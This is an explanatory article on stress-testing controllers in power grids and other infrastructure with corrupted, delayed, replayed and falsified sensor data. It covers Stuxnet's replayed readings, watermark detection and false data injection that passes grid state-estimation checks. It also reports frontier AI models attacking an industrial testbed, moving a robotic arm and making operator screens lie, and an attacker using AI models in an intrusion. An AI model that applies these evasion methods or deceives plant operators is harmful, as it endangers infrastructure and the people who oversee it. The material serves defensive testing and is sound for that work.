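# Testing AI controllers in energy and other infrastructure with corrupted, delayed and manipulated data

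## How an AI controller depends on its data, and how a test disturbs it

Power grids, water works, gas plants and large buildings run on feedback control. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, and a machine acts to close the gap. Engineers call such an installation a cyber-physical system, meaning a physical process that networked computers measure and control. In most of these systems, the controller is a fixed formula that an engineer wrote and can inspect. Researchers have tried learned rules in power systems since the 1980s, as Chen, Arnold and colleagues recount in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021). A few plant operators now use machine-learning models for part of the control.

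Both kinds of controller get all their information about the process from telemetry, the stream of measurements and status signals that equipment sends out. If the telemetry is wrong, late, missing or forged, a controller can respond correctly to a situation that does not exist. In a test with corrupted data, testers deliberately feed the controller such telemetry, in a simulation or on a test bench, and measure what happens to the plant.

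### One control cycle

The British grid has a target frequency of 50 Hz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. A battery can help hold it steady by discharging when it falls and charging when it rises. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the grid in Great Britain, buys this service under the name Dynamic Containment. NESO's *Dynamic Response Services Provider Guidance* (2024) sets out the response curve that a battery must follow. The battery does nothing while the frequency is within 0.015 Hz of the target. Beyond that, its output rises in a straight line to 5% of the contracted power at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, and then much more steeply to 100% at 0.5 Hz.

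A meter at the battery's grid connection measures the frequency and sends the reading over a network to the controller. The controller combines it with earlier readings and the battery's remaining charge into a state estimate, which is its best current guess at the condition of the grid and battery. The policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, turns this estimate into a command in megawatts. The command travels over another link to the inverter, the power electronics that serve as the actuator. The inverter changes the power flow, which slightly changes the frequency that the meter measures next.

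The battery must begin to respond within half a second of a change in frequency and reach full delivery within one second. The delays from the meter, network, estimate, policy and inverter must therefore add up to no more than half a second, or about ten readings at the 20 readings a second NESO uses to monitor the service.

Control theorists write the loop in a compact form. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, use

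x[k+1] = A·x[k] + B·ũ[k] + ω[k]
y[k] = C·x[k] + v[k]

where x is the true physical state at step k, y the measurement, and ω and v are small random noise. The matrix A describes how the process evolves by itself, B how commands move it, and C which parts of the state the sensors pick up. The controller computes a command u from the measurement it receives, ỹ. In a healthy loop the received measurement ỹ equals y, and the applied command ũ equals u. Corrupted data means that at least one of these equalities fails.

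### Which controllers count as AI

Few engineers would call NESO's response curve AI, but official definitions can be broader. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with eight partner agencies, classes even ladder logic, a traditional way of programming factory controllers, as AI without machine learning, though it concentrates on machine learning, large language models and agents. The term "AI controller" is narrower still and means a learned policy or a language-model agent that chooses control actions or recommends them to an operator. The battery's owner could replace the fixed curve with a learned policy that also weighs remaining charge and wear, without changing the rest of the loop.

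Some plants already use automatic AI control. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put several learned agents in charge of parts of the unit that removes acid gases. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the engineers trained the agents on a plant simulator, introduced them section by section, and kept the existing safety interlocks, which act regardless of the agents' commands. Preliminary results from the plant itself show savings of 10–15% of amine and steam and about 5% of power. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, automatic control of heating and cooling has started to come online in commercial buildings, and grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Deployments of learned control are still scarce, however.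 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that, outside games, language-model training and robotics, field applications are rare and few are adequately documented.

Much of the recent AI work on grids is meant to advise people. In May 2026 Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced a system that will give recommendations to planners and operators at the utility National Grid. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is evaluating advisory tools with Amazon Web Services in its research control room, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The US Department of Energy has funded further grid projects, and POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists several of them. These awards are for research that is some years away from a working control room, if it reaches one.

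The difference between advice and automatic action matters for testing because an operator who reads a recommendation has a chance to notice that a pressure or frequency makes no sense. Nobody can do that within the battery's half second. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety and latency, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also places predictive models mostly at the levels of field devices, controllers and site supervision, and language models mostly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

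### How a controller learns its policy

The learned controllers in these tests mostly come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For the battery, a simulator would present a state, such as the frequency and the remaining charge. The controller picks an action, a number of megawatts. The simulator computes the next state and pays out a reward, perhaps the income from the service minus a penalty for missing the required response and a charge for wear. Training repeats this many times over and adjusts the controller so that the expected value of

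r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

becomes as large as possible. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. What comes out of training is a policy, which researchers write as π.

Reinforcement learning (RL) commonly works in one of two ways. A value-based method learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-based method adjusts a neural network that outputs the action directly. Either approach is called deep RL when it uses a neural network with many layers.

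Chen and colleagues point out that standard RL does not explicitly include physical limits, such as the permitted voltage range or the capacity of a line. The controller learns to respect these limits only because violations reduce its reward during training. A trained policy therefore contains no equation of the grid that it could use to check a reading, unless somebody adds one. The textbook theory also assumes that the controller can observe the state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a more general version that separates the true state from the observation, and a test makes these two differ.

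### One model for missing, late and altered data

Interference with a control loop comes in three basic kinds. The taxonomy in *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2016) distinguishes jitter, data loss and data injection, and a single expression covers them all:

o(t) = m(t)·y(t−τ) + δ(t)

Here y is the true measurement and o is the observation that reaches the controller. The factor m is 1 when a reading arrives and 0 when it is lost. The delay τ is the age of the reading, and it may vary over time, which is called jitter. δ is anything added to the value, whether by a person or by something else. When m = 1, τ = 0 and δ = 0, the observation equals the true measurement. Commands can also be lost, delayed or altered on the way to the actuator, with their own m, τ and δ.

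Suppose the battery has a contract for 10 MW in each direction and follows NESO's curve. A power station trips, and the frequency falls from 50.00 Hz to 49.60 Hz over two seconds, dropping 0.1 Hz every half second. The example uses one reading every half second to keep the numbers legible. On clean readings, the controller commands 0, 0.23, 0.50, 3.67 and 6.83 MW of discharge. A single battery of this size barely affects a national grid's frequency, so the true frequency can stay the same in every variant. The table gives the reading and the command at two seconds.

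| Disturbance | Setting | Reading (Hz) | Command (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | m = 1, τ = 0, δ = 0 | 49.60 | 6.83 |
| Noise | δ random, here +0.01 Hz | 49.61 | 6.52 |
| Bias | δ constant at +0.05 Hz | 49.65 | 5.25 |
| Drift | δ grows by 0.05 Hz per second | 49.70 | 3.67 |
| Latency | τ = 0.5 s | 49.70 | 3.67 |
| Packet loss | m = 0 at 2 s, δ supplies the last value | 49.70 | 3.67 |
| Stuck sensor | frozen at 1 s, so τ = t − 1 s | 49.80 | 0.50 |
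| Replay | τ = 600 s, from a quiet period | 50.00 | 0 |
| False data | δ chosen, here +0.80 Hz | 50.40 | −6.83 (charging) |

Drift, latency and packet loss yield the same reading at that moment, so no controller could tell them apart using that reading alone. If the frequency then settles at 49.60 Hz, the delayed reading catches up half a second later and the next packet replaces the lost reading, but the drift keeps growing. The three would therefore appear equally harmful in a two-second test but not in an hour-long one.

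Packet loss needs an extra rule, because the equation alone would turn a missing reading into 0 Hz, and a controller acting on that value would discharge at full power. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, use a common remedy in which the controller keeps the last value it received. This makes lost data a special case of altered data, with δ equal to the difference between the old value and the current one. At the real rate of 20 readings a second, a single lost packet leaves a value only 0.05 seconds old, an error of 0.01 Hz in this trace. Ten packets in a row must be lost to produce the error in the table. The effect of a 10% loss rate, for example, therefore depends on whether packets are lost singly or in bursts.

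The bias also affects the battery when the grid is at exactly 50 Hz. The meter reads 50.05 Hz, so the battery charges at about 0.09 MW for as long as the fault lasts. This would eventually fill the battery, which should stay partly charged so that it can both absorb and supply power.

The equation doesn't show whether a fault or an attacker set its terms. Faults such as an aging sensor, a failed cable or a slipping clock have no aim, but an attacker picks m, τ or δ to bring about some result and may pick values that look like a fault. Teixeira and colleagues note that operators can easily detect missing packets and still attribute a deliberate blockage to a poor network. A controller has to cope with the reading whatever its origin, but the origin determines which values of m, τ and δ are likely. For example, an aging thermometer is unlikely to drift in the most damaging direction at the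 hour when an error would do the most harm.

Most control systems check incoming data in some way, usually with a residual, the difference between a measurement and the value a model predicts for it. If the last two frequency readings were 49.90 and 49.80 Hz, a simple model extends the line and predicts 49.70 Hz. If the sensor has frozen at 49.80 Hz, the residual is 0.10 Hz, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of 0.05 Hz. Half a second later, the last two readings are identical, so the model predicts the same value again and the residual returns to zero. The steady drift in the table never triggers the alarm, because the drifting readings also lie on a straight line. Real detectors use better models, but they run on the received data too, so whatever corrupts the readings also corrupts the predictions. A lower threshold leaves less room for harm but causes more false alarms when the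 data is noisy. Anand and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it keeps the residual below the threshold throughout.

### Altering the reading and altering the plant

In this literature, "attack" can mean falsifying the controller's data or disrupting the grid itself. An attacker might forge a reading of 49.60 Hz while the grid is at 50 Hz, causing the battery to discharge 6.83 MW that the grid does not need. If an attacker instead trips a power station and the frequency really falls to 49.60 Hz, the same discharge is correct. A study of an RL controller "under attack" could involve either, and results for one do not carry over to the other. For example, a filter that rejects implausible readings helps against forgery but does harm in a real emergency, when accurate readings look implausible because the event is unusual.

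Teixeira and colleagues model a physical attack as an extra term in the plant's equation that changes the state x itself, and a data attack as a change to ỹ or ũ. In the RL literature, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, an adversary replaces the state s with a false observation ν(s). The controller acts on ν(s), but the environment evolves from the true s. They contrast this with an older model, the robust Markov decision process, in which the controller observes the true state and the environment's behaviour varies within limits. The older model suits a changed mass or a line whose resistance differs from the simulator's, but it does not cover false sensor readings.

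An observation perturbation changes what the controller receives without directly changing the physical state. It reaches the plant only through the controller's own action, so its effect depends on the controller. Two policies given the same forged reading on the same grid can cause quite different damage. Such tests therefore provide information about the policy, whereas tripping a power station tests the policy and the strength of the grid together. Corrupted commands are an intermediate case, in which the actuator may do something else even when the policy has chosen well.

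### What a test has to fix in advance

*Where the disturbance enters.* The injection point is the place in the loop where a test alters or delays a signal. Wu and colleagues list five targets for attacks on deep RL: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Tampering with rewards affects training, while observations and actions are the natural targets once the controller is running. It also matters where an observation is altered. A false frequency injected at the meter has to pass the filter, the state estimate and any residual check before it reaches the policy. A test that writes the false value directly into the policy's input, which is easy in a simulator, bypasses every safeguard a real fault would meet and may overstate the harm. Security analyses often assume that an attacker tampers with sensors or actuators but not both. Anand and colleagues make this assumption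 for simplicity and admit that it may not hold in practice. An attacker who controls both and knows the whole system can stage a covert attack, which is provably undetectable.

Every test sets a perturbation budget, which limits how much, how often or in how many places the data may change. Without a limit on δ, an attacker could feed the controller anything, and the problem would be trivial. Zhang and colleagues define the budget as a set B(s) of permitted false observations for each true state s, such as all values within the sensor's error. Chen and colleagues write it as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Depending on p, ε limits the largest single change, a measure of the changes' overall size, or (at p = 0) the number of measurements that differ from the truth.

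The same budget can be harmless in one state and serious in another. If it allows an error of 0.02 Hz in the battery's frequency reading, the error shifts the output by about 0.05 MW while the true frequency is between roughly 49.80 and 49.98 Hz, where the response curve is nearly flat. Below 49.80 Hz the curve is almost twelve times as steep, and the same error shifts the output by 0.63 MW. The steep part of NESO's curve is easy to see, but a neural network may have steep parts that nobody designed or has found. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from the worst permitted perturbation is at most a constant times the largest change that it can cause in the policy's choice of actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, that constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single reward, so the theorem gives a good reason to train policies that respond smoothly but is a poor way to predict an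 actual loss.

A test can draw its disturbances at random or choose them to do the most harm. Random errors of ±0.02 Hz mostly cancel over the ten readings in half a second, but if an adversary holds the error at +0.02 Hz throughout, the battery delivers 6.20 MW instead of the 6.83 MW it should. Random tests estimate how often ordinary faults cause trouble, while adversarial tests search for the worst case within set limits on the disturbance. Both are useful, but a controller that passes a random test may still fail an adversarial one at the same noise level. Zhang and colleagues observe that an adversarial perturbation can also represent worst-case measurement noise, so the search is useful even where nobody expects an attacker.

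A white-box attack uses the controller's internal parameters to compute which change in the input will shift the action most. A black-box attack works without those parameters. Chen and colleagues simulate a version in which the attacker can query the controller and observe its inputs. The attacker raises and lowers each input slightly, finds which direction makes the outcome worse, and moves the input that way until reaching a set limit. They consider this more realistic than a white-box attack because operators guard their control algorithms, though repeated access to a working controller is also a strong assumption. Teixeira and colleagues distinguish knowledge of the system from the ability to read its signals and the ability to change them. A replay attack, for example, requires reading and changing signals but no model of the plant.

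Much of the control literature assumes that the attacker has full knowledge, which Anand and colleagues rightly defend as a worst-case benchmark. However, while one can often calculate the worst attack on a linear system exactly, an attack on a deep RL policy comes from an approximate search, so a policy that survives it might still fail against a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues had to devise two new attacks because they found the existing ones suboptimal or impractical in many cases.

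A drop in performance is meaningful only when compared with the same controller in the same scenario with clean data, and preferably also with a conventional controller under the same disturbance. Otherwise a policy that was poor to begin with can look robust. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example, a toy problem with three states in which the policy that is best on clean observations gets no reward once an adversary swaps them. A policy that acts at random, which nobody would install in practice, is unaffected by the adversary and still gets some reward.

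A controller's baseline performance on clean data can also mislead if it is measured in simulation. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), an RL controller beat a rule-based one over 90 simulated days, with operating costs of 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real installation, the RL controller lost that advantage, although the simulation model had been calibrated and the trial did not test corrupted data. Its operating costs were 8.6 against 8.3 cents, it was less energy-efficient, and it scored 3.5 against 1.1 kelvin on security of supply, where lower is better. The trial was short, and the weather or the load may have affected the results. If a simulated attack reduces a controller's performance by 10%, that loss is measured against a baseline that the real plant may never have reached.

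## Replayed and falsified readings in real incidents: Stuxnet and after

A simulated attack is more meaningful if a similar one has happened at a real plant. The one well-studied case involving replayed sensor data is Stuxnet, malware that unknown authors wrote to interfere with the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found it in 2010. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, credit Stuxnet with drawing researchers' interest to replay attacks.

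Most of the public evidence about Stuxnet comes from its code. Engineers at the security company Symantec analyzed an early version, as McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe in *Stuxnet 0.5*. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) combined his analysis of the code with photographs and film of the plant's control rooms.

### What the operators would have seen

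Natanz enriches uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges, which tolerate very little extra gas pressure. Stuxnet contained two separate attacks on the centrifuge rotors, one that raised the pressure and one that changed the speed. Only the pressure attack replayed readings.

According to both analyses, the pressure attack began by recording sensor values for 21 seconds while the plant ran normally. The code then closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and it replayed the recording in a loop. Control-room screens, software alarms and the plant's own control program all received the recorded values. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code waited up to about two hours for the pressure to rise.

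Langner thinks the attack falsified a second set of readings in a different way. Small separate controllers monitored the pressure at each stage of the process and would normally have opened relief valves. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that the code changed the calibration of their sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. In the notation of the previous section, this would be a δ that grows with the true pressure and cancels out the increase, alongside a replay with a large τ.

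The speed attack was cruder. It raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600, and a month later slowed them almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. The plant's control program stopped running during the attack, so any display of rotor speed would have kept its last value, like a stuck sensor. This would have looked normal to operators, who expect a constant speed, though Langner suspects they could have heard the change without their ear protection. Later accounts often merge the two attacks. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), for example, describes Stuxnet as replaying 21 seconds of data while the centrifuges spun too fast. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

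It is unclear how much damage either attack did. Langner points out that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the trouble seen in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause. Centrifuges at Natanz broke down often anyway, and the staff were used to seeing some of them marked as out of service. McDonald and colleagues leave open whether the pressure attack worked, and read the later switch to attacking rotor speed as a hint that the pressure attack had not fully met the attackers' goals.

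The two analyses agree on the replay but differ on some points of design. McDonald and colleagues infer that the attackers expected five times the normal pressure, at which the gas could turn solid. Langner argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out gradually, because wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have given them away. The Langner Group also disputes Symantec's account of what some of the valves do.

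The replayed recording served to keep people and alarms from stepping in. It did not trick the controller into a bad action, because the controller's actions had no effect by then. A learned policy in its place, however robust, would have made no difference. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) had already described the aim as reprogramming the controllers and hiding the changes from the operators.

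### Why a recording of a steady process passes

In 2009, a year before the discovery of Stuxnet, the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed the same kind of deception mathematically, asking whether a residual check would detect replayed readings. A small example shows why it often would not.

Take a tank in which a controller holds the pressure at a set value. Let x[k] be the deviation from that value at step k, in kilopascals (kPa), and suppose that the sensor is exact, so that y = x. The pressure follows

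x[k+1] = 0.9·x[k] + u[k] + ω[k]

where ω is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.10 kPa. The controller sends the command u[k] = −0.4·y[k]. The detector predicts the next reading from the current reading and the command, so the residual is

r[k+1] = y[k+1] − 0.9·y[k] − u[k] = ω[k]

On a healthy day, the residual consists only of the disturbance. Suppose an attacker replaces the readings with a recording from an earlier healthy day. The controller computes its commands from the recorded readings, so it sends the same commands as it did that day. The detector therefore makes the same predictions, and the residual equals that day's disturbance, again with a standard deviation of 0.10 kPa. The alarm goes off as often on the replay as on healthy data, for example in 1% of checks. The switch from live to recorded data causes a small mismatch, but it lasts for one step and is hardly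 larger than the usual noise.

Sensors in a real plant are noisy, so the controller usually works with a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state by combining each prediction with the new reading. When the replay begins, the filter's estimate differs from the one it held when the readings were recorded. Mo and Sinopoli showed that each step multiplies this difference by the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC), where A, B and C describe the plant as before, L is the controller's gain, K is the filter's gain and I is the identity matrix. If the matrix is stable, the difference shrinks towards zero and the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate. If it is unstable, the difference grows until it triggers the alarm, so some combinations of controller and filter expose a replay without any extra measure.

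The argument depends on the plant being in steady state, meaning that its average behaviour does not change over time. If the operators raise the set pressure in the tank by 1 kPa during the replay, the controller adds 0.5 kPa to every command, 0.1 to hold the higher pressure and 0.4 because the reading is 1 kPa below the new target. The recorded pressure does not respond, so the residuals centre on −0.5 kPa, five times their normal spread, and the alarm goes off almost at once. This would explain why the code in Stuxnet's pressure attack, as McDonald and colleagues report, recorded nothing until the enrichment process had settled, which could take about 30 days.

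### A secret signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to create small changes on purpose. The controller adds a new random number to each command and shares that number only with the detector. Researchers call this signal a watermark. For the tank, the command becomes u[k] = −0.4·y[k] + Δ[k], where Δ[k] is the random number for step k.

The detector includes Δ in its prediction, so on a healthy day the residual is still just the disturbance. During a replay, the recorded pressure contains the response to the old random numbers, which the superscript "old" marks here, and no response to the new ones:

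r[k+1] = ω_old[k] + Δ_old[k] − Δ[k]

If Δ has a standard deviation of 0.05 kPa, the variance of the residual rises from 0.010 to 0.015. A single reading cannot reveal the replay, because a residual of 0.12 kPa is unremarkable with or without one. The detector therefore has to average the squared residuals over many readings and raise an alarm when the average is too high. The watermark also disturbs the real pressure every day, whether or not anyone attacks. The table shows both effects for this tank, for a false alarm rate of 1% and a recording long enough not to repeat.

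| Watermark (kPa) | Normal pressure fluctuation (kPa) | Replay detected within 10 readings | Replay detected within 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.129 | 12% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 0.163 | 65% | over 99% |

A watermark as strong as the natural disturbance catches most replays within ten readings, but it makes the pressure fluctuate about 40% more. The weaker one increases the fluctuation by only 12% but is slower to catch replays, and whether 100 readings is soon enough depends on the plant. At one reading a second, 100 readings take under two minutes, which would have been quick compared with the two hours of the pressure attack but much too slow for the battery in the previous section.

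Later work tries to improve detection for the same loss of control performance. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) choose the watermark that maximises the chance of detection for a given loss of performance, and test it in simulations. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit how often the controller may add a watermark during normal operation. Their method continually updates the probability that an attack is under way, with one threshold for adding the watermark and another for raising the alarm. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) uses random delays as the secret signal.

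A more serious limit is what the attacker knows. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that the method catches attackers who listen to the signals but do not try to learn how the plant works. An attacker who has also inferred the plant's model can calculate how a healthy plant would respond to each command, including the watermark, and send those readings instead. For attackers who get past ordinary checks, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss both watermarks and a "moving target" approach, in which the defender deliberately changes the system's behaviour.

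The watermark must also have a measurable effect on the readings being checked. A 10 MW battery cannot visibly move the frequency of the British grid by randomly varying its output, so the watermark would not expose replayed frequency readings. A second frequency meter elsewhere on the grid would be a better check. The detector also needs a model of the plant. A conventional controller of the kind Mo and Sinopoli studied includes one, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may not. For such a policy, the designer would have to build the model separately and measure in trials how much the added noise worsens control, since the policy may react to it in ways that no simple formula predicts.

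In principle, a watermark would have exposed Stuxnet's replay, because a 21-second loop cannot contain the response to commands that the controller issues later. However, the malware had full control of the machine that ran the plant's program and could have interfered with a check on that machine, so the detector would have had to run on a different one.

### Incidents and laboratory tests up to 2026

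Accounts of recent attacks describe physical effects in more detail than readings. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing pressure loss and flooding. They also knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Flooding can result from a harmful command, a falsified water level or both, so these incidents cannot count as cases of false telemetry on present evidence. Nobody has publicly attributed them to AI.

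In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, in an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards control equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, so the case involved no false readings or commands to a plant.

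The consulting firm Booz Allen had frontier AI models attack an isolated testbed that stood in for a manufacturing plant, with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security reports that the models met all eight of the firm's objectives. One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the control zone. In another test, a model took over the arm and moved it. The rules required human approval before any physical action.

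The models also altered what operators saw. One of them covered the control-room display with a full-screen takeover and wrote that it could send real commands while making "the operator screens lie". Stuxnet also combined real commands with false displays, but its screens had to look ordinary for up to two hours, which is harder than producing a takeover that an operator notices immediately. The tests are good evidence that AI can help somebody reach a position to falsify readings more quickly, but weak evidence that a model could then produce a convincing set of readings for a whole process.

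An attacker may be able to falsify readings without using the network. Mohammad Al Faruque, an engineer at the University of California, told pv magazine that his group had used a controlled magnetic field to shift the readings of nearby current and voltage sensors. Solar inverters contain sensors of this type, wired directly to their controllers. Encrypting the data would not help, because the reading is already wrong when it leaves the sensor. A watermark would not help much either. In the tank, a constant offset of 0.10 kPa shifts the residual by 0.10 kPa once and by only 0.01 kPa afterwards, and the readings still respond to every secret change in the commands. Al Faruque's group is developing sensors that resist interference, but they cost more.

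He knows of no reported attack of this kind, although he thinks most would go unreported. The experiment shows that an outsider can reach the injection point at the sensor. The magazine gives no figure for how far the readings moved, so a tester could not use it to set a value of δ.

### What the record supports as a test condition

Stuxnet is a good reason to run a test in which every reading comes from an earlier period of healthy operation, the deception lasts for hours, and something else drives the plant towards damage. Most perturbation budgets rule this out. If each reading can deviate by only a few per cent, the test cannot represent an attack in which the real pressure may reach several times the displayed pressure. A filter that only rejects implausible numbers will also accept replayed readings, because they were true when recorded.

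Scoring the policy in such a test has little value, because its commands do not reach the plant. The test is more useful for evaluating the detector, the safety interlocks and whoever is supposed to notice the attack, which may be an operator or a language-model agent that advises one. Many testers will instead leave the policy connected and replay only its inputs, which is a reasonable test of a different and milder attack, in which the plant runs without feedback. In the tank, the fluctuation of the real pressure would grow from 0.115 to about 0.29 kPa and stop there, because the tank tends to settle by itself. In a process that does not settle by itself, the fluctuation would keep growing under the same replay, so the result depends at least as much on the plant as on the policy.

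Testers should also state what the attacker knows. A replay needs no model of the plant, as Teixeira and colleagues observed, but the rest of Stuxnet took much more skill. Langner infers from the detail of the pressure attack that the attackers knew the plant deeply, and he notes that a modest change in its configuration would have made the attack useless. He also warns that Stuxnet's general techniques would work elsewhere and that copying them does not take the resources of a state. These points are compatible because hiding damage and causing a particular kind of damage are separate skills. The Booz Allen tests suggest that some of the required expertise is becoming easier to acquire.

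The speed attack and ordinary faults both justify testing with frozen values, which are the easiest of these conditions to simulate. Al Faruque's experiment supports testing with an offset applied at the sensor itself, before the filters and checks. Gradual drift is worth testing even without an attacker, because CISA lists process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in industrial plants. A test could let the plant change slowly while the sensors stay accurate.

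None of the incidents above is known to have targeted a learned controller or used the small, calculated white-box perturbations that dominate research on such controllers. Stuxnet's victims ran fixed programs, and Booz Allen's models attacked conventional industrial equipment. This is only mildly reassuring, because few plants use learned controllers yet and a successful deception may never come to light. The case for testing with calculated perturbations therefore rests on the worst-case argument, which is a sound reason to run the tests but does not show how often such attacks would occur. The likelihood of a replay attack is also unknown, because only one case is well documented, and so an operator cannot say whether a watermark that makes the pressure fluctuate 12% more every day is worth having.

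## False data that passes a power grid's error checks

Replayed data passes a residual check because all its readings were correct when they were recorded. On a transmission grid, fabricated readings can pass too. The control centre uses more meters than it strictly needs and checks their readings against one another. Someone who alters enough readings in matching proportions can keep them consistent while giving the control centre a false picture of the grid.

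### How a control centre estimates the state of the grid

Operators need to know the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The meters are noisy, so software looks for the condition of the whole grid that best fits all the readings, a process called state estimation. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) lists dispatch and contingency analysis among the tasks that depend on state estimation. Contingency analysis works out what would happen if a line or power station failed.

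The linear form of the problem is

z = H·x + e

where z is the list of m readings, x the n unknown state variables and e the meter errors. This is the measurement equation from the first section in the letters that grid engineers use. In their linear approximation, the DC power flow model, x holds the voltage angles, meaning how far the alternating voltage at each bus runs ahead of or behind a reference. The power on a line is proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. The matrix H follows from the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines.

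The software picks the estimate that makes the weighted sum of squared residuals as small as possible:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹·HᵀW·z

W is a diagonal matrix that weights each meter by one over the variance of its error, so that accurate meters count for more. The software then computes the residuals z − H·x̂ and raises a bad-data alarm if their weighted sum of squares exceeds a threshold. With normally distributed errors, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold for any false alarm rate they choose. After an alarm, a common procedure drops the reading with the largest normalised residual and estimates again. These checks require spare meters, because if m equals n, any set of readings fits perfectly and the alarm never goes off.

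Suppose three equally accurate meters measure one quantity and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold for the unweighted sum of squared residuals is 0.092 at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Change | Readings | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.02 | No |
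| 3 added to the first | 13.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.0 | 6.62 | Yes |
| 3 added to all | 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 | 13.0 | 0.02 | No |
| 0.3 added to the third | 10.1, 9.9, 10.3 | 10.1 | 0.08 | No |

A large change to the first meter's reading conflicts with the readings from the other two. If all three readings change together, the estimate is wrong by 3, but the test gives the same result as on healthy data.

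### Why matching errors leave no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen on any grid with a linear model. Let the attacker add a list of errors a to the readings, with a = H·c for some list c. Then

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹·HᵀW·(z + H·c) = x̂ + c
(z + H·c) − H·(x̂ + c) = z − H·x̂

The estimate moves by exactly c (3 in the example) and the residuals stay the same, so a stricter threshold would not help. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tried such an attack on a simulated 14-bus grid in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, and the residual changed by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is a rounding error. Engineers already had methods for bad readings that support one another, but these methods first used the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong.

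The added errors need not be the same on every meter. In a grid with three buses, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines, each line has one meter and the buses have none. The true flows are 40 MW from A to B, 20 MW from B to C and 60 MW from A to C. The angle differences from A to B and from B to C must add up to the difference from A to C, so the first two flows must add up to the third. If an attacker adds 30 MW to each of the readings on B–C and A–C and leaves A–B unchanged, the three readings become 40, 50 and 90 MW, and the first two still add up to the third. The control centre's estimate of the power drawn at C is then 140 MW instead of 80 MW.

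### What the attacker has to know and reach

In the longer journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated the attack on five public grid models with 9 to 300 buses. If the attacker could choose which meters to corrupt, four were enough on every grid to cause some undetected error. A bus at the end of a single line would explain this number, because changing its angle affects only the flow readings at the two ends of that line and the power readings at the two buses it joins. Forcing one chosen variable to a chosen value without changing the others meant corrupting about ten meters in the median case, while the largest grid had 1,122 meters.

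An attacker limited to whatever meters are accessible is much worse off. With a random 30% of the meters, an attacker could introduce an undetected error in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Takiddin, 2026) warns that studies overstate an attacker's reach if they ignore limited access, since the altered readings must still agree with the untouched ones. An attacker with too few meters for a perfect match can only exploit the test's tolerance for noise. In the last row of the table, for example, altering one meter can move the estimate by 0.1 without an alarm, but not by 3.

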